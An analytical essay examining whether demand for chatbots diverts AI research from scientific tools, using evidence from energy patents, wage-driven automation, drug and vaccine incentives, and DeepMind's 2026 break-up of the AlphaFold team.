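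The number of patents can also fall while research moves in a better direction. Before 1990, most new American coal power stations had to install equipment that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Inventors made this equipment cheaper to run but had no reason to make it remove more. The 1990 Clean Air Act let companies trade permits to pollute, so every extra tonne removed was worth money. Popp found fewer patents on the equipment after the Act, but the new inventions removed more of the sulphur dioxide.

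### Car makers and path dependence

Aghion and colleagues avoided the problem with national totals by comparing companies. They followed 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005, counting only inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan. They classified patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean, and patents on internal combustion engines as dirty.

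In the study, each company's fuel price is an average of national prices, with more weight on countries where the company had taken out more patents before 1986. A company usually patents where it expects to sell, so a rise in American fuel taxes should matter more to General Motors than to Toyota. Companies facing a 10% higher fuel price filed about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Electricity prices seemed to have the opposite effect. If general worry about the climate had caused the result, the two prices should have had similar effects.

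Companies also tended to keep doing the kind of research they had done before. According to these estimates, a company with twice as many past dirty patents as an otherwise identical rival files about 47% more new dirty patents and 10% more clean ones. A company with twice as many past clean patents files about 24% more clean patents and no extra dirty ones. Companies also file more clean patents when their inventors work in countries where other companies are doing clean research.

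These figures support a weaker kind of path dependence than people often have in mind. Doubling past work leads to much less than double the new work, even after adding the effect of other companies' research. An early lead therefore lasts a long time but does not keep growing in relative terms.

The fall in dirty patents is better established than the rise in clean ones. When fuel taxes are used instead of fuel prices, the rise in clean patents drops from 10% to 4%. With an older statistical method it drops to 2%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Aghion and colleagues argue that the older method's assumptions do not suit their data. But a third method, whose results agreed with theirs over the full period, shows no effect on clean patents in a check that starts in 1991.

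Fuel prices also explain only a small part of the car industry's shift toward clean patents. Car makers filed one clean patent for every ten dirty ones in the 1980s, and six for every ten by 2005. At the estimated rates, fuel prices would have had to about triple to cause that sixfold change, and they rose far less. Something else, perhaps better batteries or stricter rules on exhaust fumes, must have caused most of the shift.

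### Why a tax is not enough

In 2012, Acemoglu, Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous applied the idea of path dependence to climate policy. In their model, dirty technology starts out more advanced, and path dependence keeps scientists working on it even when society would gain from switching.

The standard remedy for pollution is a tax equal to the damage it does. In this model, such a tax leaves a second problem unsolved. A scientist who improves clean technology makes later clean research easier, but nobody pays her for that. A very high tax could still push her into clean research, but consumers would then pay more for energy than the damage justifies. Combining a tax for the damage with a subsidy for clean research costs less.

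The subsidy can be temporary. Suppose dirty technology is twice as advanced as clean technology, and whichever one scientists work on improves by 2% a year while the other doesn't improve. If a subsidy moves all the scientists to clean research, they close the gap in 35 years. After that, clean research pays better even without the subsidy, so the government can end it. If the government waits ten years before starting the subsidy, closing the gap takes 45 years.

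Pollution depends on how easily clean technology can replace dirty technology. If the two are close substitutes, buyers abandon the dirty technology as the clean one improves. But when they are weak substitutes, economic growth keeps raising demand for both, so a temporary subsidy cannot prevent an environmental disaster. Under the paper's assumptions, the threshold between weak and close substitutes is an elasticity of substitution of 1.5.

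Some evidence supports the unpaid benefit. In a study of 13 energy-intensive industries, Popp found that the median energy patent saved $14.5 million in energy costs over the long run, while these industries spent an average of $2.25 million on research per patent. ITIF's *What Do We Know About Environmental Innovation* (2019) also concludes that correcting prices is not enough, and that support for research often leads to new inventions soon and lower costs later.

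The evidence on subsidies is mixed. Aghion and colleagues found no effect on clean car patents from public research spending. Most of the money went to energy efficiency, where it seems to have produced more patents on fuel-saving petrol and diesel engines. So subsidies may well increase innovation, but only in the technologies they fund.

A bigger difficulty is that the case for a temporary subsidy relies on very strong path dependence. Acemoglu later estimated δσ for energy at about 0.5, below the 1 needed for lock-in. If that is right, scientists would gradually return to dirty research after the subsidy ended. His 2023 paper does defend taxes and subsidies against the usual objection that governments are bad at picking winners. He argues that a government has to measure a harm or a difference in markups to correct it, but does not have to know which technology will succeed.

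### The shale gas boom

From the late 2000s, new drilling methods made natural gas much cheaper in North America. Prices elsewhere did not fall in the same way, because gas is hard to transport between continents. Cheap gas replaced a lot of coal in American power stations, which reduced carbon emissions, but it also made wind and solar power less profitable. After rising for years, green energy's share of patents began to fall.

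Acemoglu, Aghion, Lint Barrage and Hémous connected these events in a 2023 paper. In their model, a gas boom lowers emissions at first and then raises them, because fewer scientists work on clean energy. This delays the switch to clean energy and might prevent it entirely. They estimate that the boom pushed the American economy into such a trap, though a carbon tax and larger green subsidies could have made the boom beneficial.

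The decline in green patenting is the closest parallel in energy to the complaint about chatbots, since the sudden commercial success of gas seems to have drawn research away from green technology. But the evidence that gas caused the decline is mostly its timing. Green patenting also fell in Europe, where gas stayed expensive, and Western solar companies were losing business to cheaper Chinese manufacturers in the same years. Despite the drop in patents, the price of solar panels fell by around 90% during the 2010s, largely because people kept buying them and manufacturers kept getting better at mass production.

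### Expensive workers and automation

Economists have long argued that high wages encourage labour-saving machines. Acemoglu cites H. J. Habakkuk, who argued in 1962 that nineteenth-century American inventors wanted to economise on scarce skilled labour, and Robert Allen, who argued in 2009 that Britain industrialised first because its workers were more expensive than those in the rest of Europe and China. Both readings are plausible, but both countries also differed from their neighbours in many other ways.

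Ageing provides a better test. In a 2022 study, the source of the previous section's automation estimates, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that countries that aged faster installed more industrial robots per worker. Ageing alone accounts for roughly a third of the differences between countries. To rule out that automation caused the ageing, they also predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates decades earlier. The effect was strongest in industries that relied most on middle-aged workers, who do much of the manual work in factories.

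The main weakness is that ageing affects how much people save and what they buy, as well as the supply of workers. Some of the fastest-ageing countries, such as Germany and South Korea, also have large car industries, which use a lot of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjust for differences in industry, and also find a similar pattern among local areas within the United States, where such national differences matter less.

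Antoine Dechezleprêtre, David Hémous, Morten Olsen and Carlo Zanella studied how wages affect automation patents. They identified machines that replace workers by searching the text of machinery patents for words such as "robot" and "automatic". As in the car study, they used where each machine maker had taken out patents to estimate the wages its customers paid. When low-skilled workers became 10% more expensive, machine makers filed roughly 20% to 50% more automation patents. Other machinery patents did not increase, so a general boom in demand for machines is an unlikely explanation.

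They also used the Hartz reforms, a set of changes to German labour law between 2003 and 2005, as a natural experiment. The reforms made low-skilled labour cheaper by cutting benefits for the long-term unemployed and making temporary work easier to arrange. Foreign machine makers that depended more on German customers then filed relatively fewer automation patents. Germany's weak economy in those years may have contributed, but the result is consistent with the wage estimates.

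The Bracero programme, which brought Mexican workers to the United States for seasonal farm work, provides another natural experiment. The government ended it in December 1964, excluding almost half a million workers, in the hope of raising American farm workers' wages. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel showed in 2018 that wages rose no faster in states that had relied heavily on Mexican workers than in states that had employed few or none. Instead of raising wages, tomato growers bought harvesting machines, and farmers grew less of some crops that no machine could pick.

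Engineers at the University of California had developed the tomato harvester before the programme ended, so its spread is evidence about adoption rather than invention. In 2023, Shmuel San studied invention by matching patents to crops. He found that inventors produced more new technology for crops that had lost more of their workers, especially for the tasks that needed the most labour.

The evidence that expensive labour leads to more research into automation is therefore fairly strong. Studies using different methods found effects in the same direction, and in two of them a government decision changed the supply or cost of workers. The size of the effect is less certain, since even the wage estimates differ by more than a factor of two.

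### What carries over to AI

Energy inventors responded to prices within a few years, and AI researchers can probably change topics at least as quickly. ChatGPT had been available for four years by December 2026, long enough for about half of its effect on research to appear at the speed Popp estimated for energy. So if chatbots caused a large shift, it should already be visible in data on papers, jobs and budgets.

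Early leads should matter in AI as well, because a lab that spends several years on general-purpose models ends up with software, data and staff suited to building more of them. The car study suggests that such a lead would last for years but would not necessarily keep growing. Companies with a history of petrol and diesel engines also filed slightly more clean patents than companies with little history of any kind, so experience with general-purpose models might help a lab that later returns to scientific tools.

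The research on wages is most relevant to agents. An agent that handles customer complaints can save a company a salary, which a chatbot that helps someone plan a holiday usually doesn't do. If AI developers respond to wages as machine makers did, they will put more effort into agents that can finish a job alone, especially where wages are high. This somewhat supports the possibility that business demand for automated labour, rather than the popularity of chatbots, explains the shift toward agency.

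In the machinery study, only higher wages for low-skilled workers clearly increased automation. Higher pay for skilled workers tended to reduce it, probably because factories need skilled people to run the machines. But language models can do some of the work of programmers and lawyers, so high salaries in those jobs may now encourage automation too.

Another reason the energy studies are a poor guide to AI is that clean and dirty engines do the same job. Someone who buys an electric car usually doesn't need a petrol car as well, so each sale of one is a lost sale for the other. In the car study's model, expensive fuel changes research by moving buyers from dirty cars to clean ones. But chatbots and protein models mostly do different jobs, so chatbot sales don't take customers from the makers of protein models.

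Chatbots could still harm scientific tools by competing for researchers, chips and managers' attention. None of these energy studies measures this competition separately, so a fuel-price elasticity of 1 is very weak evidence about how doubling chatbot revenue would affect protein research.

The advice about subsidies also changes if chatbots and scientific tools are not substitutes. There is then probably no tipping point that a temporary subsidy could push scientific tools past, so a government that wanted more of them than the market provides would have to keep paying for them. But a few years of excitement about chatbots would not shut scientific tools out permanently, unless general-purpose models became good enough to replace them.

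## Evidence from medicines and vaccines

Medicine is a closer comparison for AI than energy is in one respect. Drugs for different diseases compete for researchers and money but not for buyers, since someone with asthma has no use for a heart drug. Chatbots and protein models are much the same. Governments sometimes change the rewards for particular medicines, and economists can see how companies react because regulators keep records of trials and approvals.

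### Larger markets and new drugs

A good new drug creates sales of its own, so comparing drug sales with the number of new drugs would be misleading. Acemoglu and Linn (2003), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using changes in the age of the American population. They worked out which age groups used each category of drug, held that usage constant, and calculated how each category's potential market changed as the population aged. They then counted how many new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in each category.

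When the potential market grew by 1%, the number of new drugs grew by 4% to 6%, including generics, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. In a later version of the paper, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) estimated the increase at 7% to 10% for all drugs and about 5% without generics. Generics responded to the current market, and other drugs to the market five years ahead. This fits their theory that companies prepare for growth they foresee, but not decades in advance, because a rival would overtake them before the new customers arrived.

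*Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2011) found a much smaller response, about 0.25% for each 1% increase in market size. One reason is that the study counted only drugs with a new active ingredient, which are harder to develop than copies or new versions of existing drugs. It also measured the market by expected sales instead of by the ages of possible customers. If insurers were becoming more generous to older patients while the number of those patients grew, 1% more patients would mean more than 1% extra sales, so the response to 1% more patients would look larger than the response to 1% more sales.

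Estimates based on sales also face reverse causation, because new drugs create sales of their own. Removing too little of those sales makes the response to market size look too large. Estimates based on population ages avoid that problem, but they can pick up other changes that affected the same age groups, such as more public research on diseases of old age. Acemoglu and Linn adjusted for several such influences and still found a large effect.

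The larger estimates are hard to believe for anything beyond small changes. If a market grows by 1% and the number of new drugs by 5%, sales per new drug fall by almost 4%, and it is unclear why companies would accept that. In the simplest version of Acemoglu and Linn's model, the market and the number of new drugs grow at about the same rate. If each 1% of market growth brought 5% more new drugs, doubling a market would multiply new drugs by 32, whereas at 0.25% it would bring 19% more. The market for chatbots grew from almost nothing, so the smaller estimate is probably the safer guide. At that rate, a tenfold larger market would bring 1.8 times as many new products, far below the factor of 14 from the automation data.

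### Three vaccine policies

Between 1986 and 1993, the American government made three changes that raised the profits companies could expect from certain vaccines. It set up a compensation fund that protected the makers of several childhood vaccines, including those for polio and whooping cough, from lawsuits. It recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants. And Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began paying the full cost of flu vaccination. Officials wanted more people to get existing vaccines, not to encourage research, so these changes make a good natural experiment for testing how expected profits affect research.

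Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, compared vaccine development for the six affected diseases or groups of diseases with vaccine development for 26 others. Before the policies, companies started about 0.5 clinical trials a year for each affected disease. The policies added 1.2 to 1.3 a year, which Finkelstein describes as a 2.5-fold increase. The rise began about a year after each policy and continued until the data ended in 1999. The raw numbers show a clear rise for whooping cough, diphtheria and tetanus, hepatitis B and flu, but not for polio or for measles, mumps and rubella.

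After seven years or more, the number of newly approved vaccines rose too. But Finkelstein found no clear increase in animal testing or patents, even when she allowed for delays of up to ten years. An earlier version of the work, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, describes the extra trials as the commercialisation of existing technology. Vaccine makers told her they routinely shelved projects after animal testing if the product did not look profitable. When the policies made some of these projects worth finishing, the companies could start trials quickly. Almost all the extra trials in the first three years came from companies that already sold vaccines and were therefore more likely to have shelved projects.

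In AI too, demand may bring out new products much faster than new science. Google researchers had published the transformer years before ChatGPT, so given Finkelstein's results, we would expect a rush of chatbots after 2022 even if few researchers had changed what they studied. Product launches are therefore a poor measure of a shift in research.

However, the evidence of no effect on early research is weak. Finkelstein had poor data on animal testing, and few vaccine discoveries end up in patents. Her best estimate for company patents was an increase of 0.2 a year for each disease, compared with an average of 0.27, which would be a large effect if it were real. For animal tests, her figures are consistent with anything from a moderate fall to roughly a doubling.

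Acemoglu suggests that companies may have already known enough to improve these six vaccines without new science. He points to Covid-19, when huge demand led to entirely new vaccines and a new body of research. But the Covid-19 vaccines built on many years of earlier work on messenger RNA and coronaviruses, much of it publicly funded. Governments also paid for research and factories, as well as promising to buy doses.

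Finkelstein also checked whether the extra trials took resources from other vaccines, and found no sign of it. Trials of vaccines against the unaffected diseases kept increasing throughout the period. She thinks this is because a trial mainly requires money and volunteers, and drug companies can find more of both. AI labs can't expand their supply of advanced chips and experienced researchers as easily, so chatbots could well displace other work even though the vaccines didn't. Still, the result shows that rapid growth in one line of research doesn't always take resources from others.

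More research was not always useful. The existing hepatitis B vaccine already worked in about 95% of people, so Finkelstein classes the additional research on it, about $20 million a year, as a wasteful attempt by companies to take each other's customers. The existing flu vaccine worked in at most 58% of people, which left much more room for improvement. She credits the Medicare policy with a nasal flu vaccine approved in 2003, and values the improvement at $4.3 billion a year or more. But she assumes that older people would use the nasal vaccine, and the FDA approved it only for people under 50.

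### Cancer drugs and the length of trials

A company that invents a drug usually patents it before testing it on people, because a rival might patent it first. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, so each year of testing removes a year of protected sales. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) studied how this affects cancer research in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*.

Two trials of prostate cancer treatments were published in 2011. One tested a drug in men whose cancer had spread. Researchers could see within about a year that the drug was extending lives, and the whole trial took three years. The other trial studied men whose cancer had not spread. Researchers had to follow these patients for about nine years, and the trial took 18. A company paid for the short trial, and the government's National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

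Their model compares the years in which a company can profit from a drug with all the years in which the drug is useful. If a drug reaches the market L years after the patent filing, the company's share is

share = 1 − d<sup>20−L</sup>

where d is how much a year of sales is worth compared with a year of sales one year earlier. It is below 1 because money now is worth more than money later and because a better drug may come along. Society discounts the future for these reasons too, but companies may be more impatient than that, for example because managers want results while they are still in the job. The table shows the company's share if d is 0.95, and if an impatient company takes off a further 5% for each year of waiting.

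| | 3 years to market | 18 years to market |
|---|---|---|
| Patent starts at invention | 58% | 10% |
| Patent starts at invention, impatient company | 36% | 4% |
| Patent starts at first sale | 64% | 64% |
| Patent starts at first sale, impatient company | 38% | 18% |

Starting the patent term at the first sale removes all of the bias against slow research only if companies are no more impatient than society. If they are more impatient, some of the bias remains.

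To see whether companies behave this way, Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with records of how long patients survived. They used survival time to estimate how long a trial would take, since most cancer trials have to show that patients live longer.

| Patients | Alive after five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer has returned | few (not measured) | 17,679 |
| Cancer has spread to distant parts of the body | about 10% | 11,923 |
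| Cancer has spread nearby | about 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer has not spread | about 70% | 6,083 |
| No cancer yet (prevention) | not applicable | 523 |

They then looked at 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Combinations with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 9% fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients, or for the years of life they lost to the cancer, made little difference.

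This pattern could also arise because early cancers are harder to study, or because patients close to death are willing to pay more. Budish and colleagues tested these explanations with leukaemias and lymphomas. The FDA accepts blood counts and similar measures as evidence that a drug for these cancers works, so companies don't have to wait to see how long patients live. These blood cancers had about 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival, and those with longer survival did not have fewer trials. The blood cancers that kill quickly do not have more trials than other fast-killing cancers. We would expect them to if blood cancers were just easier to research.

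This shows that shorter trials attract research, but it doesn't show that companies are making a mistake, because society also prefers quick results. So Budish and colleagues compared companies with public funders. Where the survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were roughly 9% fewer publicly funded trials and 13% fewer privately funded ones. Almost all of the about 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor were publicly funded. All six drugs the FDA had approved to prevent cancer had relied on publicly funded trials or on a substitute measure such as a blood count.

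The comparison with public funders has two weaknesses. The sponsor is unknown for about half of the trials, though this would bias the result only if the missing data were related to patient survival. Public funders may also choose long trials because companies avoid them, in which case their choices are not a neutral standard for what society needs. But if public funders are making up for trials that companies avoid, that would also suggest that companies do too little long-term research.

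Budish and colleagues estimate that an extra year of delay reduces research by 7% to 23%, and that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long delays. The second estimate is rough because they assume that other cancers would have gained from shorter trials as blood cancers did. They also can't tell from their data how much of the bias comes from patents and how much from impatience.

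Doctors disagree about how far to rely on substitute measures. Men with more advanced prostate cancer tend to have higher levels of a protein called PSA, but the protein does not cause the disease to progress, so a drug that lowers PSA might not help anyone live longer. If regulators accepted a bad measure, companies would do more research without producing better treatments.

### Does the same bias favour chatbots?

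OpenAI began selling a ChatGPT subscription about two months after releasing the chatbot, while a drug found with AI may take ten years to reach patients. A company that cares too much about quick returns would choose the chatbot even if the drug were worth more to society.

But the patent part of the argument has little to do with chatbots. AI companies protect their best models mainly by keeping them secret, so they do not depend on a 20-year patent. Like any other drug, one found with AI loses patent time during its trials, with or without chatbots. AI might weaken the bias if it shortened trials or found reliable early signs that a drug works.

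Chatbots also earn money for a shorter time than drugs. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of becoming obsolete each year, and income loses 5% of its value for each year it is delayed. The model then earns the equivalent of about 1.9 years of profit. At the same rate, a drug that takes ten years to develop and then has ten years of patent left earns the equivalent of 4.8 years of profit. If only one drug in ten succeeds, this falls to about 0.5 years, so in this example the risk of failure, rather than the long wait, makes the drug look worse than the chatbot. That risk also lowers the drug's expected value to society, so a company that takes it into account is not being short-sighted.

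The comparison is weakest for scientific tools. A lab can find out whether a tool works without waiting ten years, by checking a predicted protein structure against one that biologists have already worked out, or a weather forecast against the next day's weather. Like blood counts in leukaemia, these checks give an early result. A lab can also sell access to a tool as soon as it works and leave the long trials to its customers. Only companies that use AI to develop their own drugs have to wait for the trials to finish.

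AI companies seem willing to wait for returns if they expect those returns to be large enough. DeepMind spent years on research without adding to Google's profits, and the investors who funded OpenAI before ChatGPT also had to wait. This suggests that the size of the expected market has done more to draw AI companies to general-purpose models than the speed of the first payments. Impatience could still matter when a lab has to choose between a chatbot and a scientific project with no customers yet.

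### The Orphan Drug Act

Some governments have tried to make neglected research more profitable. In 1983, the United States passed the Orphan Drug Act for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. The act gave companies a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials, and Congress later cut the credit to a quarter. It also barred the FDA from approving a competitor's version of the same drug for the same disease for seven years. This period starts when the FDA approves the drug, so a long trial does not shorten it. Budish and colleagues suggest similar protection to counter the bias against slow research.

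Fewer than ten drugs for rare diseases came to market in the decade before the Orphan Drug Act, and hundreds have come since. Genetics and biotechnology advanced greatly over the same period, so not all of the increase can be attributed to the Act. As Acemoglu and Linn report, Frank Lichtenberg and Joel Waldfogel found that deaths fell more after the Act among people with rare diseases than among people with other diseases. This comparison is more convincing, though better diagnosis or new science could have helped one group more than the other.

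In 2008, Wesley Yin showed that the Orphan Drug Act led to a lasting increase in new trials for the more common rare diseases, but only a temporary increase for the rarest. A tax credit makes research cheaper but doesn't increase the number of patients, so it works best for diseases that already had almost enough patients to make a drug profitable.

Critics also say that companies use the Act for research they would have done anyway. A company can define a small group of patients within a common disease and apply for the benefits meant for rare ones. Yin later found that part of the response to the Act went to such subgroups. The arthritis drug Humira, one of the best-selling drugs in history, received orphan status for several less common conditions. Targeting a subgroup can be legitimate, because some cancer patients, for example, may need a different drug from others. But the practice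 makes the number of orphan drugs a poor measure of how much the Act has helped people with rare diseases.

A similar subsidy for scientific AI tools would have the same problem. If companies could claim it for any model with a scientific use, a chatbot company might call its existing product a research assistant and collect the money without changing its plans.

### A promise to buy vaccines

The economist Michael Kremer proposed another approach in the early 2000s. Governments would promise to buy a vaccine if someone developed it, rather than fund the research. Companies would then decide which research was most promising, and governments would pay nothing for failures.

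In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and kills many young children in poor countries. Companies had to agree to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, they received an extra $3.50 for each of the early doses, to help cover the cost of building factories.

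In a 2020 review of the results, Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that three vaccines had been developed and more than 150 million children immunised, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Donors might have bought some of these vaccines without the commitment, however, so it may not deserve credit for all of these benefits. Better evidence that the commitment helped is that pneumococcal vaccines spread through poor countries years faster than rotavirus vaccines, which had no such commitment. But the two vaccines differ in other ways, and with only one pneumococcal programme to study, nobody can be sure how much of the difference in speed the commitment caused.

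The commitment is weak evidence on whether money can produce new science. Pfizer already sold an earlier pneumococcal vaccine in rich countries, and both Pfizer and GSK were far along with newer ones when the scheme began. As in Finkelstein's study, the promise of more sales mostly helped bring to market products that companies had already developed.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières argued that the scheme overpaid two large companies that were earning billions from the same vaccines elsewhere. The Serum Institute of India later offered its own vaccine for $2 a dose, which gives the complaint some support. Defenders reply that companies would not have built enough factories to supply poor countries if the price had been lower, and that the Serum Institute's vaccine arrived about ten years after the scheme began. The dispute is hard to settle because only the companies knew what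 their doses cost to make.

A purchase commitment also requires the buyer to describe in advance what it wants. A buyer can do this for a vaccine, and could do it for a weather model by setting a required accuracy. It would be much harder to do for a tool whose uses scientists discover only after they have it.

### Diseases of people who cannot pay

For most diseases of poor countries, nobody has made such a promise. Lichtenberg (2005) found that companies develop more drugs for diseases that cause more illness in rich countries, but that illness in poor countries has no such effect. The same was true of other medical innovation, though the difference was smaller. Lichtenberg thinks this is most likely because companies have little or no incentive to develop medicines for people who can't afford them. More recently, Acemoglu and colleagues also found that medical research follows the burden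 of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones.

Profit may not be the only reason, because academic researchers show a similar bias. James Evans, Jae-Mahn Shim and John Ioannidis compared the years of healthy life lost to 111 conditions with the number of medical articles about each. In Newswise's *Local and Market Driven Priorities Widen Global Health Gap*, one of them says that researchers respond to the illnesses around them, including "Grandma's problems". Rich countries do most of the research, so even scientists with no interest in profit study what makes people there ill.

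Georgia Tech's *Study Reveals Risk of Widening Divide in Global Health Research* (2025) reports that the mismatch between research and illness has shrunk since 1999, but mostly by accident. A likely reason is that people in poorer countries increasingly suffer from conditions such as heart disease and diabetes, which rich countries were already studying. The researchers expect the mismatch to grow again, especially if the United States cuts global health research funding.

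Medical research neglected poor countries long before companies sold chatbots. In 2015, as now, a lab that wanted to build an AI tool for a disease such as sleeping sickness would have had few paying customers and would have needed a government, a charity or a rich parent company to fund it.

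## What the leading labs did with their science teams

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the team behind AlphaFold. Google had funded DeepMind's science for years without needing a profit from it, so if selling chatbots draws research away from scientific tools, the effect should be easy to see there. Meta laid off its protein researchers in 2023, and OpenAI dissolved its science group in April 2026. All three decisions fit that explanation, but each has other plausible causes.

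### DeepMind from 2023 to 2025

DeepMind kept releasing scientific tools after it merged with Google Brain in April 2023. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) describes several of them. Pushmeet Kohli founded and leads DeepMind's AI for Science programme.

| Released | Scientific tool | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AlphaMissense | whether swapping one amino acid in a protein is likely to cause disease |
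| November 2023 | GNoME | which arrangements of atoms form stable materials |
| May 2024 | AlphaFold 3 | how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and possible drugs |
| June 2025 | AlphaGenome | how small changes in DNA affect the control of genes |

The merger clearly did not end this work, but the table is limited evidence of how many new projects the lab started afterwards, because scientific tools take years to build. DeepMind's first version of AlphaFold led the field in 2018, yet Kohli says it was not accurate enough to be useful, and the team spent two more years on a new design. AlphaGenome continues research that DeepMind published in 2021. If the lab started fewer projects after ChatGPT, the effect might not be visible until about 2026.

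The tools also differ in value. GNoME proposed 2.2 million new materials, 380,000 of them probably stable. Kohli equates this to 800 years of progress. Two materials chemists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined some of its proposals in 2024 and found little evidence of materials that were new, credible and useful.

Kohli's team chose what he calls "root node" problems, meaning bottlenecks whose solution would open up a lot of other research. He wanted only problems that scientists did not expect to solve by ordinary methods within ten years. For each problem, the lab gathered specialists from several fields, built a tool for that problem alone and kept going until it worked.

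Over the same years the lab took on more product work. In October 2024, the month Hassabis and John Jumper won their Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, Google moved the team behind the Gemini app into DeepMind. In Google's *The AI opportunity*, chief executive Sundar Pichai said this would bring new models into the app faster and improve feedback between the two teams. In June 2025, Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, also became Google's "chief AI architect", reporting directly to Pichai, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025).

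### The break-up of the AlphaFold team

The Financial Times found that DeepMind had moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other work over the previous year. DeepMind confirmed the moves, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Some researchers went to projects built on Gemini, and others to enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics. Another group joined Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that Alphabet spun out of DeepMind in 2021. Nearly a quarter of DeepMind's full-time authors on the original papers had left the company.

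DeepMind lost a quarter of the AlphaFold 2 authors in the five years after it published the system in 2021. That is between 5% and 6% a year, which is low for a technology company. Where the other authors went matters more, but there seem to be no public figures for each destination. Researchers who moved to enzyme design are probably still building scientific tools, while those who moved to Gemini probably aren't. If most of the other authors went to enzymes, fusion, genomics and Isomorphic, Alphabet's work on scientific tools may hardly have shrunk.

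Kohli described a change of direction to the Financial Times. He said "our strategy over the last nine years has been to focus on grand challenges", with a concrete goal for each project, and then said, "The strategy has evolved." PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* reports that the lab is now also developing Gemini-powered systems to help scientists and eventually automate parts of their work. The Decoder goes further than Kohli and says DeepMind is abandoning its old approach. DeepMind said the moves reflected its changing scientific priorities, according to ifeng's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026).

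Google had already launched some of the new systems in May 2026 under the name Gemini for Science. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) lists two of them: Co-Scientist, which proposes hypotheses, and Empirical Research Assistance, which helps scientists write research software. Both use general-purpose models. DeepMind was therefore still working on science, but some of that work had moved from narrow tools to broader, more agentic systems.

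Chatbot sales are only one possible reason for that change. An MIT Technology Review article, *Google I/O showed how the path for AI-driven science is shifting* (2026), argues that huge efforts on very specialised tools are harder to justify when autonomous AI scientists are expected soon. A lab that believed this would change its plans even if nobody paid for a chatbot. Still, DeepMind could build these systems quickly because it already had Gemini, and Google had put much of its talent and computing power into Gemini after ChatGPT appeared. Without chatbots, DeepMind might have adopted the same strategy some years later and built more tools like AlphaFold in the meantime.

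### The view that the work was largely complete

Some of the scientists who know AlphaFold best are not alarmed by the break-up. John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland, co-founded the contest that AlphaFold 2 dominated in 2020, in which researchers predict protein structures that biologists have determined but not yet released. He said at the time that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, he calls DeepMind's decision "not surprising". The company had chosen a problem where success would be unmistakable, succeeded, and then looked for another.

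Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group developed some of the methods that AlphaFold built on, would have done the same. "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" she asks.

A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, so before August 2025. The Financial Times placed them within the past year. Both accounts could be partly right if the team dispersed gradually. If the spokesperson is right, many of the moves came soon after AlphaFold 3 and the Nobel Prize, a natural time to start something new, and before the rush into coding agents in 2026.

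DeepMind released code for AlphaFold 3 in late 2024 and let academic researchers use the trained model. Independent teams have since built their own versions, including the Boltz models from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. AlphaFold's public database and prediction server are still running. Moult doubts that the break-up will make AlphaFold less useful, "because other people are now doing it, too". If he is right, the decision did little harm to science.

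Moult is less confident about the rest of structural biology. Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes or how other molecules will bind to the proteins. Academic groups have reproduced and extended a published design, but inventing one is harder, and AlphaFold 2 took a large team and a great deal of computing power. Kohli writes that his own scientists at DeepMind are working on how proteins move and what they do.

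DeepMind had ended a famous project before. In 2017, after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, the company retired the program from competition and moved its researchers to other problems. It would probably have broken up the AlphaFold team even without chatbots. But chatbots may well have affected what DeepMind did next. After its success at Go, it turned to protein folding, another problem with a clear goal. After AlphaFold, it moved some of the team to Gemini.

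There is also some evidence of commercial pressure. According to Scientific American, Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. Any free scientific tool would have that problem, even at a company without a chatbot. But Gemini's success would have made the missing revenue more noticeable, since Google could now make money by using the same researchers and chips for Gemini.

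### John Jumper's move to coding

Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, is the clearest example of someone moving from a scientific tool to agents. Early in 2026 he and his colleague Jonas Adler joined Code Strike, a group inside Google that was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding. *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Singh, 2026) reports that on 19 June Jumper announced he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years. Adler and another AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic.

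Coding agents sell mainly to programmers and companies, so Jumper's first move fits better with business demand steering research than with consumer demand doing so. But the move may have had nothing to do with customers. A good coding agent can speed up a lab's own research, so a lab that wanted to reach AGI first would put strong people on coding even if it had nothing to sell.

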